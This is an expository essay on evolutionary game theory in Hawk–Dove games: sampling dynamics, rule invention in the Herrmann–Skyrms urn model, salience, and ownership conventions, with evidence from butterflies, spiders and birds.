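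The result holds for any monotone process, in which an action becomes more common exactly when it has a higher payoff than the alternative. *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games* (Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber, 2021) gives a short proof adapted from work by Ryan Oprea and colleagues. Plotting x against y gives a square, which the mixed equilibrium divides into four rectangles. If one population has more Hawks than at that equilibrium and the other has fewer, the first keeps gaining Hawks and the second keeps losing them until they reach a convention. If both have more, both lose Hawks, and if both have fewer, both gain them. In either case, they enter one of the two rectangles where one population has more Hawks and the other has fewer, unless they arrive exactly at the mixed equilibrium.

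In game B, members of the Hawk population permanently get 3 and members of the Dove population permanently get 1. The same equations describe a single population whose members sometimes arrive first and sometimes second, if each person has a separate habit for each role. Then x is the share who press when first and y is the share who press when second. Everyone takes both roles and averages 2. In this version, people only have to be slightly more inclined to press in one role than in the other, so no mutant with a complete rule such as press-if-first is needed.

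### Learning from a few opponents

In a monotone process, the action with the higher average payoff always becomes more common. People who have seen only a few encounters may not know which action that is. Arigapudi and colleagues therefore studied populations in which newcomers steadily replace existing members, and each newcomer chooses an action after seeing a small random sample.

Let w(p) be the share of newcomers who choose Hawk when a share p of the other population plays Hawk. The populations then follow

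dx/dt = w(y) − x and dy/dt = w(x) − y.

Suppose both populations are at a mixed state with equal shares of Hawks. If one extra percentage point of Hawks in one population reduces the share of newcomers choosing Hawk in the other by s points, a small gap between the populations grows at rate s − 1. The mixed state is therefore stable if s is below 1 and unstable if it is above 1.

In one version of the model, newcomers know the payoffs, watch k members of the other population, and choose the best reply to what they saw. If k is 3 in game B, they press when at most one of the three pressed. When half the agents are Hawks, s is 1.5, so the populations move apart and reach a convention. Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2023, revised 2025) proved in *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* that whenever everyone in a population has the same sample size, and it is larger than 1, almost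 every starting point leads to a convention. Poor information alone therefore doesn't prevent conventions in this version.

Unequal information can prevent populations from reaching a correlated equilibrium. Suppose that in game A, 90% of the newcomers on each side see one opponent, and the other 10% know the true share of Hawks. Newcomers who see one opponent press if that opponent yielded. The well-informed press only if less than a third of the other side are Hawks. Both populations can then settle where the share of Hawks, p, satisfies p = 0.9(1 − p), which is about 47%. A small change in p doesn't affect what the well-informed do, so s is only 0.9 and the mixture is stable.

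The average payoff at that mixture is about 3.9, compared with 4.5 under a cue that gives each person both roles equally often. Hawks earn 3.7 and Doves earn 4.1, so most newcomers who press are making a mistake. The state is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, and because the two sides choose independently, it isn't a correlated equilibrium either. The two conventions are also stable, so where the populations start determines whether they reach one of them or stay at the mixture.

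Arigapudi and colleagues give two reasons why people with small samples might not learn to collect larger ones. First, good data may be expensive for newcomers, such as the first-time buyers who keep entering a housing market. Second, people tend to trust small samples more than they should.

For some payoffs, sampling can make the conventions themselves unstable. Compare what a player gains by pressing rather than yielding against a Dove with what she gains by yielding rather than pressing against a Hawk, and let c be the larger gain divided by the smaller. It is 1 in game B and 2 in game A. If θ(k) is the share of newcomers who sample k opponents, the same on both sides, Arigapudi and colleagues' theorem implies that both conventions are unstable when

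θ(1) × Σₖ kθ(k) > 1,

where the sum covers sample sizes smaller than c + 1. No mixture of sample sizes satisfies this in game A or game B. But suppose a Hawk gets 11 against a Dove, who gets 1, while two Doves get 6 each and two Hawks get nothing. Then c is 5. If half the newcomers sample one opponent and half sample five, the left-hand side is 0.5 × (0.5 + 2.5) = 1.5.

The convention fails because small deviations from it spread. Suppose a few members of the Hawk population start playing Dove. A newcomer to the Dove population who samples five opponents is about five times as likely to see one of them as a newcomer who samples only one, and seeing one is enough to make her play Hawk. In the Hawk population, only newcomers who sample a single opponent switch to Dove when they see an unexpected Hawk. Multiplying the two effects gives 1.5, which is above 1, so the deviations grow. Both populations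 end up at about 63% Hawks from almost any starting point.

Larger samples don't always help when the payoffs are more extreme. In an example with c = 20, half of each population samples three opponents and the other half samples a thousand. A mixture with about 77% Hawks in each population is stable, and at that mixture 59% of meetings are fights.

### Learning by trying both actions

In the other version of the model, newcomers don't need to know the payoff table or see what their opponents do. A newcomer tries each action k times, or looks at the payoffs others got from it in k meetings, and adopts the action with the higher average payoff. Here mixing can be stable even if everyone has the same sample size.

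Suppose that in game B with k = 2, the first population is all Hawk and the second all Dove. A newcomer to the second population tries each action twice. She gets 1 each time she plays Dove and normally gets nothing when she plays Hawk. But if one opponent in her Hawk trials plays Dove, she gets 3 in total from Hawk, compared with 2 from Dove, and becomes a Hawk. Because she tries Hawk twice, this is about twice as likely as meeting such an opponent in a single trial. A newcomer to the first population is equally sensitive to one opponent who plays Hawk in her Hawk trials, because this reduces her total from Hawk to 3, while Dove gives her 4. Rare deviations in each population therefore produce about twice as many in the other, and the convention breaks down.

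The table gives the outcomes in game B for different numbers of trials, if newcomers break ties by tossing a coin.

| Trials of each action | Where the two populations settle |
|---|---|
| 2 | Half Hawks in both |
| 3 | About 79% Hawks in one and 21% in the other |
| 4 | Half Hawks in both, or a convention, depending on the start |
| 5 | A convention |

With three trials, the populations respond only partly to the cue, and neither side presses or yields every time. Arigapudi and Heller (2025) allow for outcomes like this in *Stable mixing in Hawk–Dove Games under best experienced payoff dynamics*. They show convergence to one of the interior states, where both populations contain both types but not necessarily in equal shares, whereas the 2021 paper emphasised convergence to a mixture with equal shares of Hawks.

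To compare games, we can scale the payoffs so that two Hawks get 0 each and two Doves get 1 each. Let g be the extra amount a Hawk gets against a Dove, and l the amount a Dove loses by meeting a Hawk. Arigapudi and colleagues show that if nobody tries either action more than twice and some people try each action twice, almost every starting point leads to equal mixing when g + 2l is above 1, and to a convention when it is below 1. In both game A and game B, g + 2l is 1.5.

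More trials usually restore the conventions, but the number required depends on the payoffs. If g and l are close enough to 1, equal mixing is stable when everyone makes the same number of trials of each action, up to 19, and becomes unstable at 20. (The 2021 paper says it is enough for g and l to exceed 1/k, but the simplification in its proof needs them to exceed about 1 − 1/k. With g = l = 0.4 and five trials, equal mixing is unstable.)

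The 2021 paper also reports calculations for 270 combinations of payoffs and sample sizes. Most combinations led to conventions when newcomers watched opponents and chose a best reply. When newcomers instead compared payoffs from trials, about half of the combinations led to conventions and half to equal mixing.

These results limit the claim that strict correlated equilibria persist under almost any reasonable process. Sandholm, Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2019), in *Stability for Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics*, found more generally that a strict Nash equilibrium need not be stable when people choose by trying each strategy a few times. The earlier stability theorems don't apply because they assume that lower payoffs slow a strategy's growth. Lucky results in those few trials can make a strategy spread despite its lower average payoff.

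Small samples cause even more trouble if people compare whole rules. Suppose everyone in a single population follows press-if-first, and a newcomer tries each rule once. If she arrives first when she tries "always Hawk" and then second when she tries press-if-first, she gets 3 and then 1, so she rejects press-if-first even though nobody has deviated from the convention. A person who compares pressing with yielding separately for each role avoids this mistake.

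Some indirect evidence comes from markets. Arigapudi and colleagues cite Bradley Larsen's finding that bargaining fails in about 35% of wholesale used-car auctions in which the highest bid is below the seller's reserve price. Larsen thought that uncertainty about the other side's preferences explained only a small part of the lost trade. Stable mixing would produce failures like these, but the data don't show how many past deals each trader had seen.

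### When one side has seen more than the other

If sample sizes differ between the two populations but not within them, conventions still form, and the difference can determine which population gets the better role. In *Memory Retrieval and Harshness of Conflict in the Hawk-Dove Game*, Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues (2021) modelled two finite populations whose members draw random samples from a shared record of past meetings. Members usually choose the best reply to their sample but occasionally make a mistake. Over a very long time, a run of mistakes can overturn either convention, and the populations spend most of their time at the one that is harder to overturn.

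Which population becomes the Hawks depends on what share of a player's opponents must yield for pressing to be her better choice. Bilancini and colleagues call a conflict harsh if that share is more than half, and mild if it is less. The population with the larger samples tends to become the Hawks in a harsh conflict, and the population with the smaller samples tends to in a mild one.

In Game A, pressing is better than yielding only if more than two-thirds of the other side yield. Suppose one side samples 12 past meetings and the other samples 4. If the side with the smaller samples is currently the Hawks, the convention can be overturned when just two players on the other side press by mistake, since a player who sees two Hawks among four opponents will yield. If the side with the larger samples is the Hawks, overturning the convention takes at least three mistakes. So in the long run the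 side with the larger samples usually presses.

Write α* for the share of opponents who must yield, and k₁ and k₂ for the larger and smaller sample sizes. In a harsh conflict, the larger-sample side is certain to be favoured in this way if

k₁ − 1/(1 − α*) ≥ k₂ ≥ 1/(2α* − 1).

In a mild conflict, the smaller-sample side is certain to be favoured if the same condition holds with 1 − α* in place of α*. When the samples are the same size, neither convention has an advantage. In the deterministic two-population model, by contrast, the initial shares of Hawks determine which side wins, and no later mistakes can reverse the outcome.

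### Telling the two sides apart

All the two-population models assume that people know which side they are on and meet only members of the other side. If people in a single population can't tell the roles apart, every monotone process leads to the mixed equilibrium. Arigapudi and colleagues note that sampling also leads to a mixture in that case, though with somewhat different proportions.

Many real situations fall between these cases. Suppose a member of either population meets someone from the other with probability κ and someone from her own otherwise, and can't tell which population her opponent is from. A member of the first population then faces a Hawk with probability κy + (1 − κ)x. In game B, a small gap between the two populations' shares of Hawks grows at rate κ − 1/2 under the replicator dynamics. If most meetings are within populations, the gap closes and both populations settle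 at half Hawks. If most are between populations, one population still becomes all Hawk and the other all Dove.

This arrangement can yield low payoffs. If 60% of meetings are between populations, the Hawks fight one another in the other 40% of their meetings. They average 1.8 and the Doves average 1.4, so the overall average is 1.6, only slightly above the 1.5 from mixing. If the Hawks could recognise members of their own population, they could keep playing Hawk against outsiders and use another cue, such as who arrived first, among themselves.

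## Where the cues come from

Most of the models so far use order of arrival as the cue, but they would work the same way if the parties compared their heights or their thumbs. Ilan Eshel made the point about thumbs to challenge a standard explanation in biology. In 1976 John Maynard Smith and Geoffrey Parker had proposed that animals avoid fights over territory by letting the owner keep it. In *Do Animals Respect Ownership?* (1989), Maynard Smith generalized the idea, arguing that if two animals compete for something and can discern some asymmetry between them, letting that asymmetry settle the contest without a fight is evolutionarily stable.

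Eshel didn't dispute the mathematics. But priority for the longer thumb would be just as stable, so stability can't explain why we see one rule and not the other. Herrmann and Skyrms find some irony in this, since Maynard Smith and George Price had introduced the ESS to identify where real populations might end up.

Biologists have offered many explanations of why owners should have priority over intruders, when the reverse rule is equally stable. Herrmann and Skyrms ask instead why a population has rules about ownership at all, rather than about something else, such as thumbs. They want to explain how a population gets the set of rules that selection then chooses among, a gap Skyrms had acknowledged in his own argument.

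### An urn that produces new rules

The model builds on learning by reinforcement. An agent has an urn with a coloured ball for each action. She draws a ball at random and takes the action of that colour. She then puts the ball back and adds more of the same colour in proportion to her payoff, so actions that have brought high payoffs become more likely.

The same urn can represent a population if each ball is an individual, its colour is the individual's strategy, and the added balls are offspring. Schreiber (2001), in *Urn Models, Replicator Processes, and Random Genetic Drift*, studied urns in which pairs of balls meet and reproduce at rates that depend on both colours. With game B's payoffs, drawing a Hawk and a Dove adds three Hawks and one Dove.

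Such an urn can only multiply colours it already contains. To introduce new ones, Herrmann and Skyrms borrowed a device Fred Hoppe published in 1984, in a model where types differ in name but not in fitness. Hoppe's urn contains a black ball. Whoever draws it puts it back and adds a ball of a colour the urn has never held. Any other ball goes back with one more of its own colour. If the urn starts with only the black ball, it has about 5 colours on average after 100 draws, 7.5 after 1,000 and 10 after 10,000. New colours never stop appearing, but they appear more and more slowly, which is why, according to *Signaling in an Unknown World*, researchers have long used the urn to represent discovery.

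*Inventing new signals* (Alexander, Skyrms and Zabell 2012) had already let the players of a signalling game invent signals as they played. Skyrms told Marshall that in simulations the players always learned to signal, and that players who started at a poor equilibrium escaped it by inventing new signals. A new signal doesn't require new entries in the payoff table, because it affects payoffs only through the acts it leads to. The same is true of a new rule in Hawk–Dove. Whatever the rule takes into account, a player following it still plays Hawk or Dove, and the original game already gives the payoffs for those acts.

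Herrmann and Skyrms start with one Hawk, one Dove and two mutator balls. Every individual has an endless list of visible traits, such as thumb length or brightness of plumage, each with a random value between 0 and 1. The first draw of the "big" mutator ball adds an individual with the rule Big 1, which is to play Hawk if its first trait is larger than its opponent's and Dove otherwise. The second draw adds Big 2, which uses the second trait, and so on. The "small" mutator ball adds the reverse rules, Small 1, Small 2 and so on, under which the individual with the smaller value plays Hawk.

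In each round the model draws one ball. If it is a mutator, a new rule enters. If not, 1% of the population (at least two individuals) pair off at random, play game B and reproduce according to their payoffs, and no individual dies.

Offspring inherit their parent's rule but get fresh random traits. This matters because thumbs, unlike order of arrival, don't change from one meeting to the next. If everybody follows Big 1, an individual whose trait has the value v presses in a share v of her meetings and averages

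3v + (1 − v) = 1 + 2v.

Someone at 0.9 averages 2.8 and someone at 0.1 averages 1.2. The quarter of the population below 0.25 do worse than the 1.5 they would get in a population of Hawks and Doves without a convention. None of them can do better by switching alone, since pressing against someone who presses yields 0. If offspring inherited thumbs as well as rules, long-thumbed lines would multiply faster, and a trait might become correlated with a particular strategy. Cue-following can break down when that happens, as with a Hawk who always arrives first. Drawing the traits afresh ensures that no rule gains an advantage from the traits of those who follow it.

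### Why only one rule can last

With two traits in play, the payoffs to the row strategy are these:

| | Hawk | Dove | Big 1 | Small 1 | Big 2 | Small 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| **Dove** | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| **Big 1** | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| **Small 1** | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| **Big 2** | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
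| **Small 2** | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |

As with order of arrival, two followers of the same rule average 2, followers of opposite rules average 1, and followers of rules about different traits average 1.5.

A rule's lead over the average of a Hawk and a Dove is therefore still half the difference between its share of the population and its reverse's share. Rules about other traits don't affect that lead.

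Herrmann and Skyrms find four kinds of Nash equilibrium:

| Population | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Half Hawks and half Doves | 1.5 |
| Mixed convention: half follow a rule about one trait, half a rule about the other | 1.75 |
| Contradictory: each rule has as many followers as its reverse, and there are as many Hawks as Doves | 1.5 |
| Pure convention: everyone follows the same rule | 2 |

Only the pure convention is evolutionarily stable. Cue-followers displace the mixture of Hawks and Doves, as in Skyrms's earlier argument. In an evenly split mixed convention, followers of Big 1 and Big 2 both average 1.75 and everyone else does worse. But if Big 1 rises to 51%, its followers average 1.755 and Big 2's average 1.745, so Big 1's lead grows. Contradictory equilibria fail in a similar way once any rule has a few more followers than its reverse.

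In a pure convention, the natives average 2, while a rare Hawk, Dove or follower of another trait averages 1.5 and a rare follower of the reverse rule averages 1. These averages don't depend on how many traits the population has yet to notice. Any of those traits could have supported the convention, but none can displace it once it is established, as Eshel described.

### How often a convention took over

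Herrmann and Skyrms ran 500 simulations at each of six lengths, from 100 to 600 rounds. They counted a convention as having taken over if one rule made up more than 75% of the population at the end. This happened in 5.6% of the 100-round runs. In more than half of the 100-round runs, Hawks and Doves together still made up more than 75% of the population. The share of takeovers rose to 26.2% in the 600-round runs, the longest their computers could manage for the full set.

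In another 300 runs of 400 rounds each, they recorded which rule won when a convention took over. Appearing early helped a rule considerably but did not guarantee that it would win. The first rule to appear won 59.4% of the time, the second won 19.4%, and a later rule won the remaining 21.2%.

Populations with a convention also grew larger. Each meeting between two followers of the same rule adds four individuals, compared with an average of three at the mixture of Hawks and Doves. Herrmann and Skyrms suggest this could matter if groups compete and larger groups have an advantage. But the suggestion depends on the payoffs of game B. In game A, a meeting adds 9 on average under a public cue and 9 1/3 without one, so competition between groups would favour those with no convention.

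### Why takeover was so slow

Under the replicator dynamics, a cue rule takes over from any mixture of Hawks and Doves if the reverse rule is absent. The success rate of 26.2% is consistent with this result because little selection happens in 600 rounds.

Schreiber proved that the shares of the colours in a growing urn follow the replicator equation in small, noisy steps. If x(n) lists the shares after n updates and N is the number of balls, then roughly

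x(n + 1) − x(n) = (1/N) [g(x(n)) + noise],

where g is the right-hand side of the replicator equation and the noise averages to zero. One pair of balls changes a large urn very little. Herrmann and Skyrms partly make up for this by drawing 1% of the population at a time, but even then a round adds only about 1.5% to the population, so it does about 1.5% of the work of a full generation. The population reaches 200 after roughly 70 rounds, and the other 530 rounds amount to about eight generations. In the replicator calculation for game B, a rule that started at 1% needed about 310 generations to reach half the population.

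If chance played no further part after the population reached 200, a rule with 10% of the population at that point would have only about 13% by round 600 and would need about 2,400 rounds to pass 75%. To pass 75% by round 600, it would need to have about 40% when the population reached 200.

A rule can reach 40% that quickly through luck, but not through selection. Suppose one individual out of ten follows Big 1 and happens to press against a Dove. She has three offspring and the Dove has one, so her rule jumps from 10% of the population to 29%. In a population of 10,000, the same meeting would barely change the rule's share. By Schreiber's estimates, chance is most likely to overcome selection in small populations where individual meetings have very different outcomes. The successful runs were probably those in which a rule got lucky early on, and in most of the others selection still needed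 more time when the computers stopped.

Herrmann and Skyrms leave the long-run behaviour open, including whether a convention would eventually take over. In *Generalized Urn Models of Evolutionary Processes*, Benaïm, Schreiber and Tarrès (2004) proved that growing urns of this general kind reach each attainable stable state with positive probability and almost surely avoid a broad class of unstable ones. The half-and-half mixture of Hawks and Doves is a delicate case, because a rare rule's advantage shrinks to zero as its share does. Still, the noise fades as the population grows, so a rule that keeps a positive share should eventually benefit from even a weak advantage.

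A run can also fail to produce any rule, because there are only ever two mutator balls and they are rarely drawn once the urn fills up. By a rough calculation, a run produces about four rules in all, most of them before the population reaches 200, and about one run in fifty produces none. The list of possible traits is endless, but a population's convention comes from the few that happened to come up while it was small.

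### What the inventors already know

Nothing in the urn dies, so a new rule needs to appear only once. In a population of constant size, by contrast, a lone cue-follower has no advantage and her line will probably die out. Schreiber's urns allow for death, and Herrmann and Skyrms list it among the changes worth trying. They expect that anything that affects population size could alter the chance of a takeover.

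A bigger assumption is that the mutator balls supply rules that are ready to use. Suppose a mutant plays Hawk whenever her own thumb is longer than average, without looking at her opponent's. Two such mutants choose independently and average 1.5, as if they had tossed coins. A rule based only on the opponent's thumb would do no better. The benefit comes from comparing the two thumbs. Every rule in the model makes this comparison from the start, applies it to the right contest, and specifies a move for either outcome. Selection then only determines which comparison survives.

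*Self-assembling games* (2015), by Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett, treats the structure of a game, including the stimuli to which agents are sensitive, as something that can evolve. An agent might apply a disposition she learned in one task to a new aspect of nature. For example, an animal that already compares sizes when choosing food could perhaps come to compare them in a contest. Herrmann and Skyrms's model doesn't include this kind of history, so we can't use it to predict which comparisons a population is likely to try.

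The model also allows only rules based on a single trait, and that trait can't affect payoffs. The second restriction excludes many of the differences that biologists care about most, such as strength. In *Multiple Asymmetry and Concord Resolutions of a Conflict* (2001), Eshel and Emilia Sansone study animals that differ both in size and in whether they own a territory. They find that priority for the owner can give way, at least partly, to priority for the stronger, depending on conditions such as the availability of habitats. When cues affect payoffs, selection can favor some cues over others, so the choice of cue depends less on history.

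### Superstitions that come true

Herrmann and Skyrms mention one notable exception to the neglect of invention. Morsky and Akçay (2019), in *Evolution of social norms and correlated equilibria*, model agents who form expectations about one another. A norm in their model prescribes what its holder should do when she observes certain events, and describes what the people she meets will do. The events don't affect anyone's payoff, and agents pick up beliefs about them at random.

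In *How superstitions spread* (2019), a University of Pennsylvania account of his work with Morsky, Erol Akçay gives the example of a cyclist who sees a black cat as she and another cyclist approach an intersection without a traffic light. She may decide that the cat means she should stop, or that the other cyclist will. The cat has nothing to do with the traffic, but acting on the belief can benefit her if it fits what other cyclists believe. In the model, people follow a norm only when its prescription makes sense given its description, and they imitate the beliefs of those who do well. Morsky and Akçay showed that a norm can be evolutionarily stable only if it is consistent, meaning that its prescription is a good choice when everyone else follows the norm.

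A conspicuous cue works for Hawk–Dove only if it puts the two parties in different positions, for example if the cat crosses in front of only one cyclist. If both cyclists see the cat and both think it means "stop", they both stop, and neither knows who should go first.

Puelma Touzel (2026), in *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas*, works through a simplified version of the model under the replicator dynamics. The main example is game A with all payoffs halved. Nature privately shows each agent "Hawk" or "Dove". It shows "Dove" to both with probability β, and otherwise shows "Hawk" to one and "Dove" to the other. If β is 1/3, this is the one-third device.

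Agents can obey the cue they see or do the reverse. At β = 0 the two rules are mirror images, but as β rises, obedient agents more often meet as two Doves, while agents who follow the reverse rule more often meet as two Hawks. Puelma Touzel accordingly finds that the vast majority of starting points lead to obedience when β is 1/2, and that a significant share lead to the reverse rule when β is 1/5.

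Two of the other findings need correcting. Puelma Touzel leaves out agents who always play Dove, arguing that no belief could make this rational, but it is the best reply for someone who expects others always to play Hawk. Without these agents, the reverse rule is stable whenever β is below 1/3, but including them lowers that threshold to 1/5. If β is 1/3, for example, agents who follow the reverse rule average 3 in the original payoffs of game A, while an agent among them who always plays Dove averages 3 1/3.

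A population of agents who randomise independently is unstable. Puelma Touzel reports that it is always stable, though a disturbance of one part in a thousand is enough to upset it. With the one-third device, an obedient agent earns 5 against another obedient agent, while an agent who randomises earns 4 2/3 against an obedient agent. Obedient agents therefore have an advantage of a third of a point times their share of the population. The paper's test doesn't detect this advantage because it uses only growth rates in the limit where newcomers are vanishingly rare, and there the advantage is zero. A smaller disturbance still grows, but takes longer. This is Skyrms's takeover argument with private information in place of a public cue.

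This work only partly answers Eshel, who asked how agents pick out the events worth attending to. Morsky and Akçay explain how people could come to coordinate on an event unrelated to what they are doing, without anyone designing the arrangement. But the environment and the correlations in it are given from the start, and Puelma Touzel assumes that agents have already picked out the events worth attending to.

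An appendix to Puelma Touzel's paper suggests that the events might come from the previous round of play. Each pair of agents could observe what another pair did in that round, and each agent could copy one member of that pair. The agents would then need no external device. But if they all copy faithfully, the pattern of play stays the same from round to round, whatever it was at first. Copying could therefore keep a convention going, but the convention's origin would still lie in the population's history.

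### Salience

People notice some differences more than others. Thomas Schelling observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can often coordinate by choosing whatever stands out. Lewis used the idea to explain how some conventions begin, and Robert Sugden and others have since developed it further. If most people notice who was holding something and hardly anyone notices thumbs, we would expect rules about possession.

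Herrmann and Skyrms suggest reading the order in which rules appear in their model as an order of salience. On that reading, the most salient trait is the most likely basis for a convention but loses about two times in five. The comparison is imperfect. An early rule does well in the urn because it enters a small population, where its first follower makes up a larger share and one lucky meeting counts for more. In real life, a salient difference also has an advantage because many people may start to act on it at the same time.

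That advantage can be decisive in a large population. Suppose that in game B, 2% of the population starts with one rule, 1% starts with a rule about a different trait, and the rest are split equally between Hawks and Doves. A rule's lead over Hawks and Doves is proportional to its share, so the more common rule starts with twice the lead as well as twice the followers. It reaches half the population after about 155 generations, when the other rule is still at about 1%. So a modest difference in what people notice at the start can determine which convention they adopt, if chance effects average out.

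Salience helps less with the direction of the rule. People can notice that thumbs differ in length without knowing whether the longer or the shorter should win. A salient rule also may not appeal to everyone. *The emergence of division of labour through decentralized social sanctioning* describes a focal point as a default choice from which it would be irrational to deviate when one knows that others are trying to coordinate. But in Hawk–Dove, each party also wants to win. If the longer thumb won, people with short thumbs would prefer almost any other cue, however prominent thumbs were, although they would still do best to yield once everyone else followed the rule.

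Eshel's claim that thumbs would work as well as ownership also assumes that people can read both cues equally well. If each party independently misreads a cue with probability e, the rule's lead over Hawks and Doves in game B becomes

(1 − 2e)²/2

times its share. Two people's thumbs are often nearly the same length, so mistakes would be common. If people misread thumbs one time in ten and never misread who came first, the lead is 0.32 times the share for the thumb rule and 0.5 times the share for the arrival rule. From equal starts, the arrival rule wins.

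But if a population has already settled on thumbs, its members average 1.82 despite their mistakes, and a newcomer who goes by order of arrival averages 1.5 among them. The better cue therefore can't spread from a small start. Even when cues differ in quality, one has to know which of them people began to use first.

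## Ownership and group membership as cues

Biologists have studied ownership more closely than any other cue, so it offers the best chance to check whether real populations settle conflicts by convention.

### The owner's rule and its reverse

In Maynard Smith and Parker's 1976 model, two animals dispute a territory. Winning it is worth V, and losing a fight subtracts C from an animal's payoff. Grafen (1987) sets out the payoffs in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*. Two Hawks average (V − C)/2 each, because each wins half the time. A Hawk takes V from a Dove, who gets nothing, and two Doves average V/2 each.

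The "bourgeois" rule is to play Hawk as owner and Dove as intruder. An intruder who meets a bourgeois owner gets nothing by playing Dove and (V − C)/2 by playing Hawk, so she does better with Dove if V is less than C. An owner who meets a bourgeois intruder gets V by playing Hawk and only V/2 by playing Dove. Bourgeois is therefore a strict equilibrium, and an ESS, whenever V is less than C.

This argument still works if we swap the words "owner" and "intruder", so the reverse rule, playing Dove as owner and Hawk as intruder, is stable under the same condition. Biologists call this rule anti-bourgeois or "paradoxical".

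One of the two rules is much more common than the other. In a 2015 review, Tom Sherratt and Mike Mesterton-Gibbons found that animals often leave the first finder of something valuable unchallenged, while good examples of owners giving it up without a contest are rare.

The oldest explanation is that the reverse rule leads to an endless exchange. If two of its followers keep meeting at the same site, the owner leaves, the intruder becomes the owner, and they swap again at the next meeting. But that alone doesn't make the rule worse, because in game B each would alternate between 3 and 1 and average 2, the same as under bourgeois. The exchange is wasteful only if moving lowers a player's payoff or if an owner has to stay for a while to benefit.

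In *Zebra Spiders May Use Uncorrelated Asymmetries to Settle Contests*, Jacques and Dill (1980) quote Parker's 1978 suggestion of another weakness in the reverse rule. A displaced owner could walk a short way off and come back as a newcomer entitled to the site. It is much harder for an intruder to pass as the owner.

### How a small advantage tips the balance

In most explanations, owners differ from intruders in some way that affects payoffs. An owner may value the site more, perhaps because she knows where the food is, or she may be the better fighter.

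Take game B, and suppose that an owner who presses against a Dove gets 3 + δ instead of 3. All the other payoffs stay the same. Let b be the share of the population that follows bourgeois, a the share that follows the reverse rule, and d the share of Doves. Then

f(bourgeois) − f(reverse) = (b − a) + δ(b + d)/2.

The first term is the old contest between opposite rules, which the more numerous side wins. The second is the bonus, which a bourgeois agent collects when she owns the site and the intruder yields. She is the owner half the time. Followers of the reverse rule never collect the bonus, because they don't press when they own the site.

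In a population of 45% Hawks, 45% Doves, 4% bourgeois and 6% followers of the reverse rule, the reverse rule earns 1.51 without a bonus and bourgeois earns 1.49, so the reverse rule takes over. If δ is 0.2, which adds only about 7% to the owner's prize, bourgeois earns 1.54 and the reverse rule still earns 1.51, so bourgeois takes over.

Such a small bonus matters because it works from the start, when both rules are rare. The difference between their shares is tiny then, but a bourgeois owner gets the bonus from every Dove she meets. According to *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks*, Skyrms similarly argues in the 2014 edition of his book that learners who respond to slight inequalities in the value of a territory, or in the owner's fighting ability, will strongly favour bourgeois.

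The bonus doesn't remove the reverse rule from a population that already follows it. Owners in that population always face Hawks, so they never collect the bonus. A lone bourgeois mutant averages 1 while everyone else averages 2, however large δ is. Respect for ownership is therefore still a convention in the sense used here, because another rule would also have worked.

An advantage in fighting can have a stronger effect. If owners win so many fights that a fight is worth 1.2 to them on average, an owner does better by fighting an intruder than by yielding and getting 1. The reverse rule is then no longer an equilibrium, which leaves only bourgeois. In that case respect for ownership isn't a convention. The intruder withdraws because the owner will fight whatever anyone else does.

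An owner's readiness to fight can also evolve together with the intruder's caution. In *Punish the thief*, Hinsch and Komdeur (2017) modelled owners who vary in their willingness to defend what they have. If potential thieves can find out how willing a given owner is, selection favours thieves who avoid fierce owners, which in turn favours fierceness. This feedback can maintain ownership even when defence does little or nothing to stop a theft in progress.

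### Butterflies, spiders and wasps

The most famous evidence for an arbitrary ownership rule comes from speckled wood butterflies. In the summer of 1976, the biologist Nick Davies noticed that males in a wood near Oxford guarded patches of sunlight on the ground, where they waited for females. If another male flew in, the two spiralled up together for a few seconds and the intruder left.

Davies caught owners in a net, waited for another male to settle in the patch, and then released the old owner. As he told Sridhar (2018), in *Revisiting Davies 1978*, the newcomer won every time, even if it had been there for only a minute or two. Owners that he released onto an empty patch quickly got it back, which suggested that captivity hadn't weakened them. In about five cases, Davies put a second male in an occupied patch without the owner noticing. When the two met, they fought much harder than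 usual.

As the bourgeois rule predicts, the winner changes when the roles change, and the two parties fight when both are in the owner's role. Davies had not read Maynard Smith and Parker's paper when he began, but theorists eagerly took up his results.

Later work on the same species conflicts with Davies's account. Wickman and Wiklund (1983), in *Territorial defence and its seasonal decline in the speckled wood butterfly*, filmed males fighting aggressively over sunspots, in encounters that averaged 50 and 85 seconds on the first two days. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, describe field observations in which an owner left its patch for a while, another male moved in, and the first owner typically won it back, which contradicts Davies's central result. They also describe a cage experiment in which a male that had recently met females near a territory persisted longer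 in contests over it.

In *Residency effects in animal contests*, Kemp and Wiklund (2004) reported experiments on two populations of speckled wood butterflies and concluded that ownership was not an arbitrary cue in this species. They also ruled out a rival theory that the warmer male wins. Their results suggested that more aggressive males tend to become owners, and that winning makes them more likely to win again.

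The patches also help males find mates. In *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly*, Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues (2007) found that the resident male in an enclosure with a single sunspot got about twice as many matings as the non-resident, mainly because males usually discovered females when the females flew through the sunlight.

Davies now thinks that he adopted the arbitrary-cue explanation too quickly. Sunspots were plentiful that summer, and most males got one if they waited, so an intruder had little reason to fight for a patch when another would soon be free. Grafen doubts that the brief flights were contests. An intruder that knows the owner will win has no reason to challenge the owner, so it was probably just checking whether the patch was occupied.

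*Territorial defence in the great tit (Parus major)* describes an experiment in which Krebs removed resident pairs and released them after replacements had moved in. The longer the replacements had held the territory, the more likely they were to beat the old residents. A simple rule of "owner wins" does not explain this effect. It would be expected if ownership mattered because of what the owner has learned or invested, since a bird that has spent longer in a territory may know it better and have more to lose.

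Zebra spiders are a better candidate for an arbitrary rule. Jacques and Dill put females on an artificial wall and recorded 304 contests, in which the spiders spread their forelegs at each other until one retreated. Stationary spiders won 74 of 80 contests, while wandering spiders won 84 of 224, mostly against other wanderers. Hunger made no difference, and in the wild the spiders usually stay in one place for less than two minutes, so a given piece of wall can't be worth much to them. Still, this was a laboratory study, and some wild spiders seem to keep to one area, so familiar ground may have some value.

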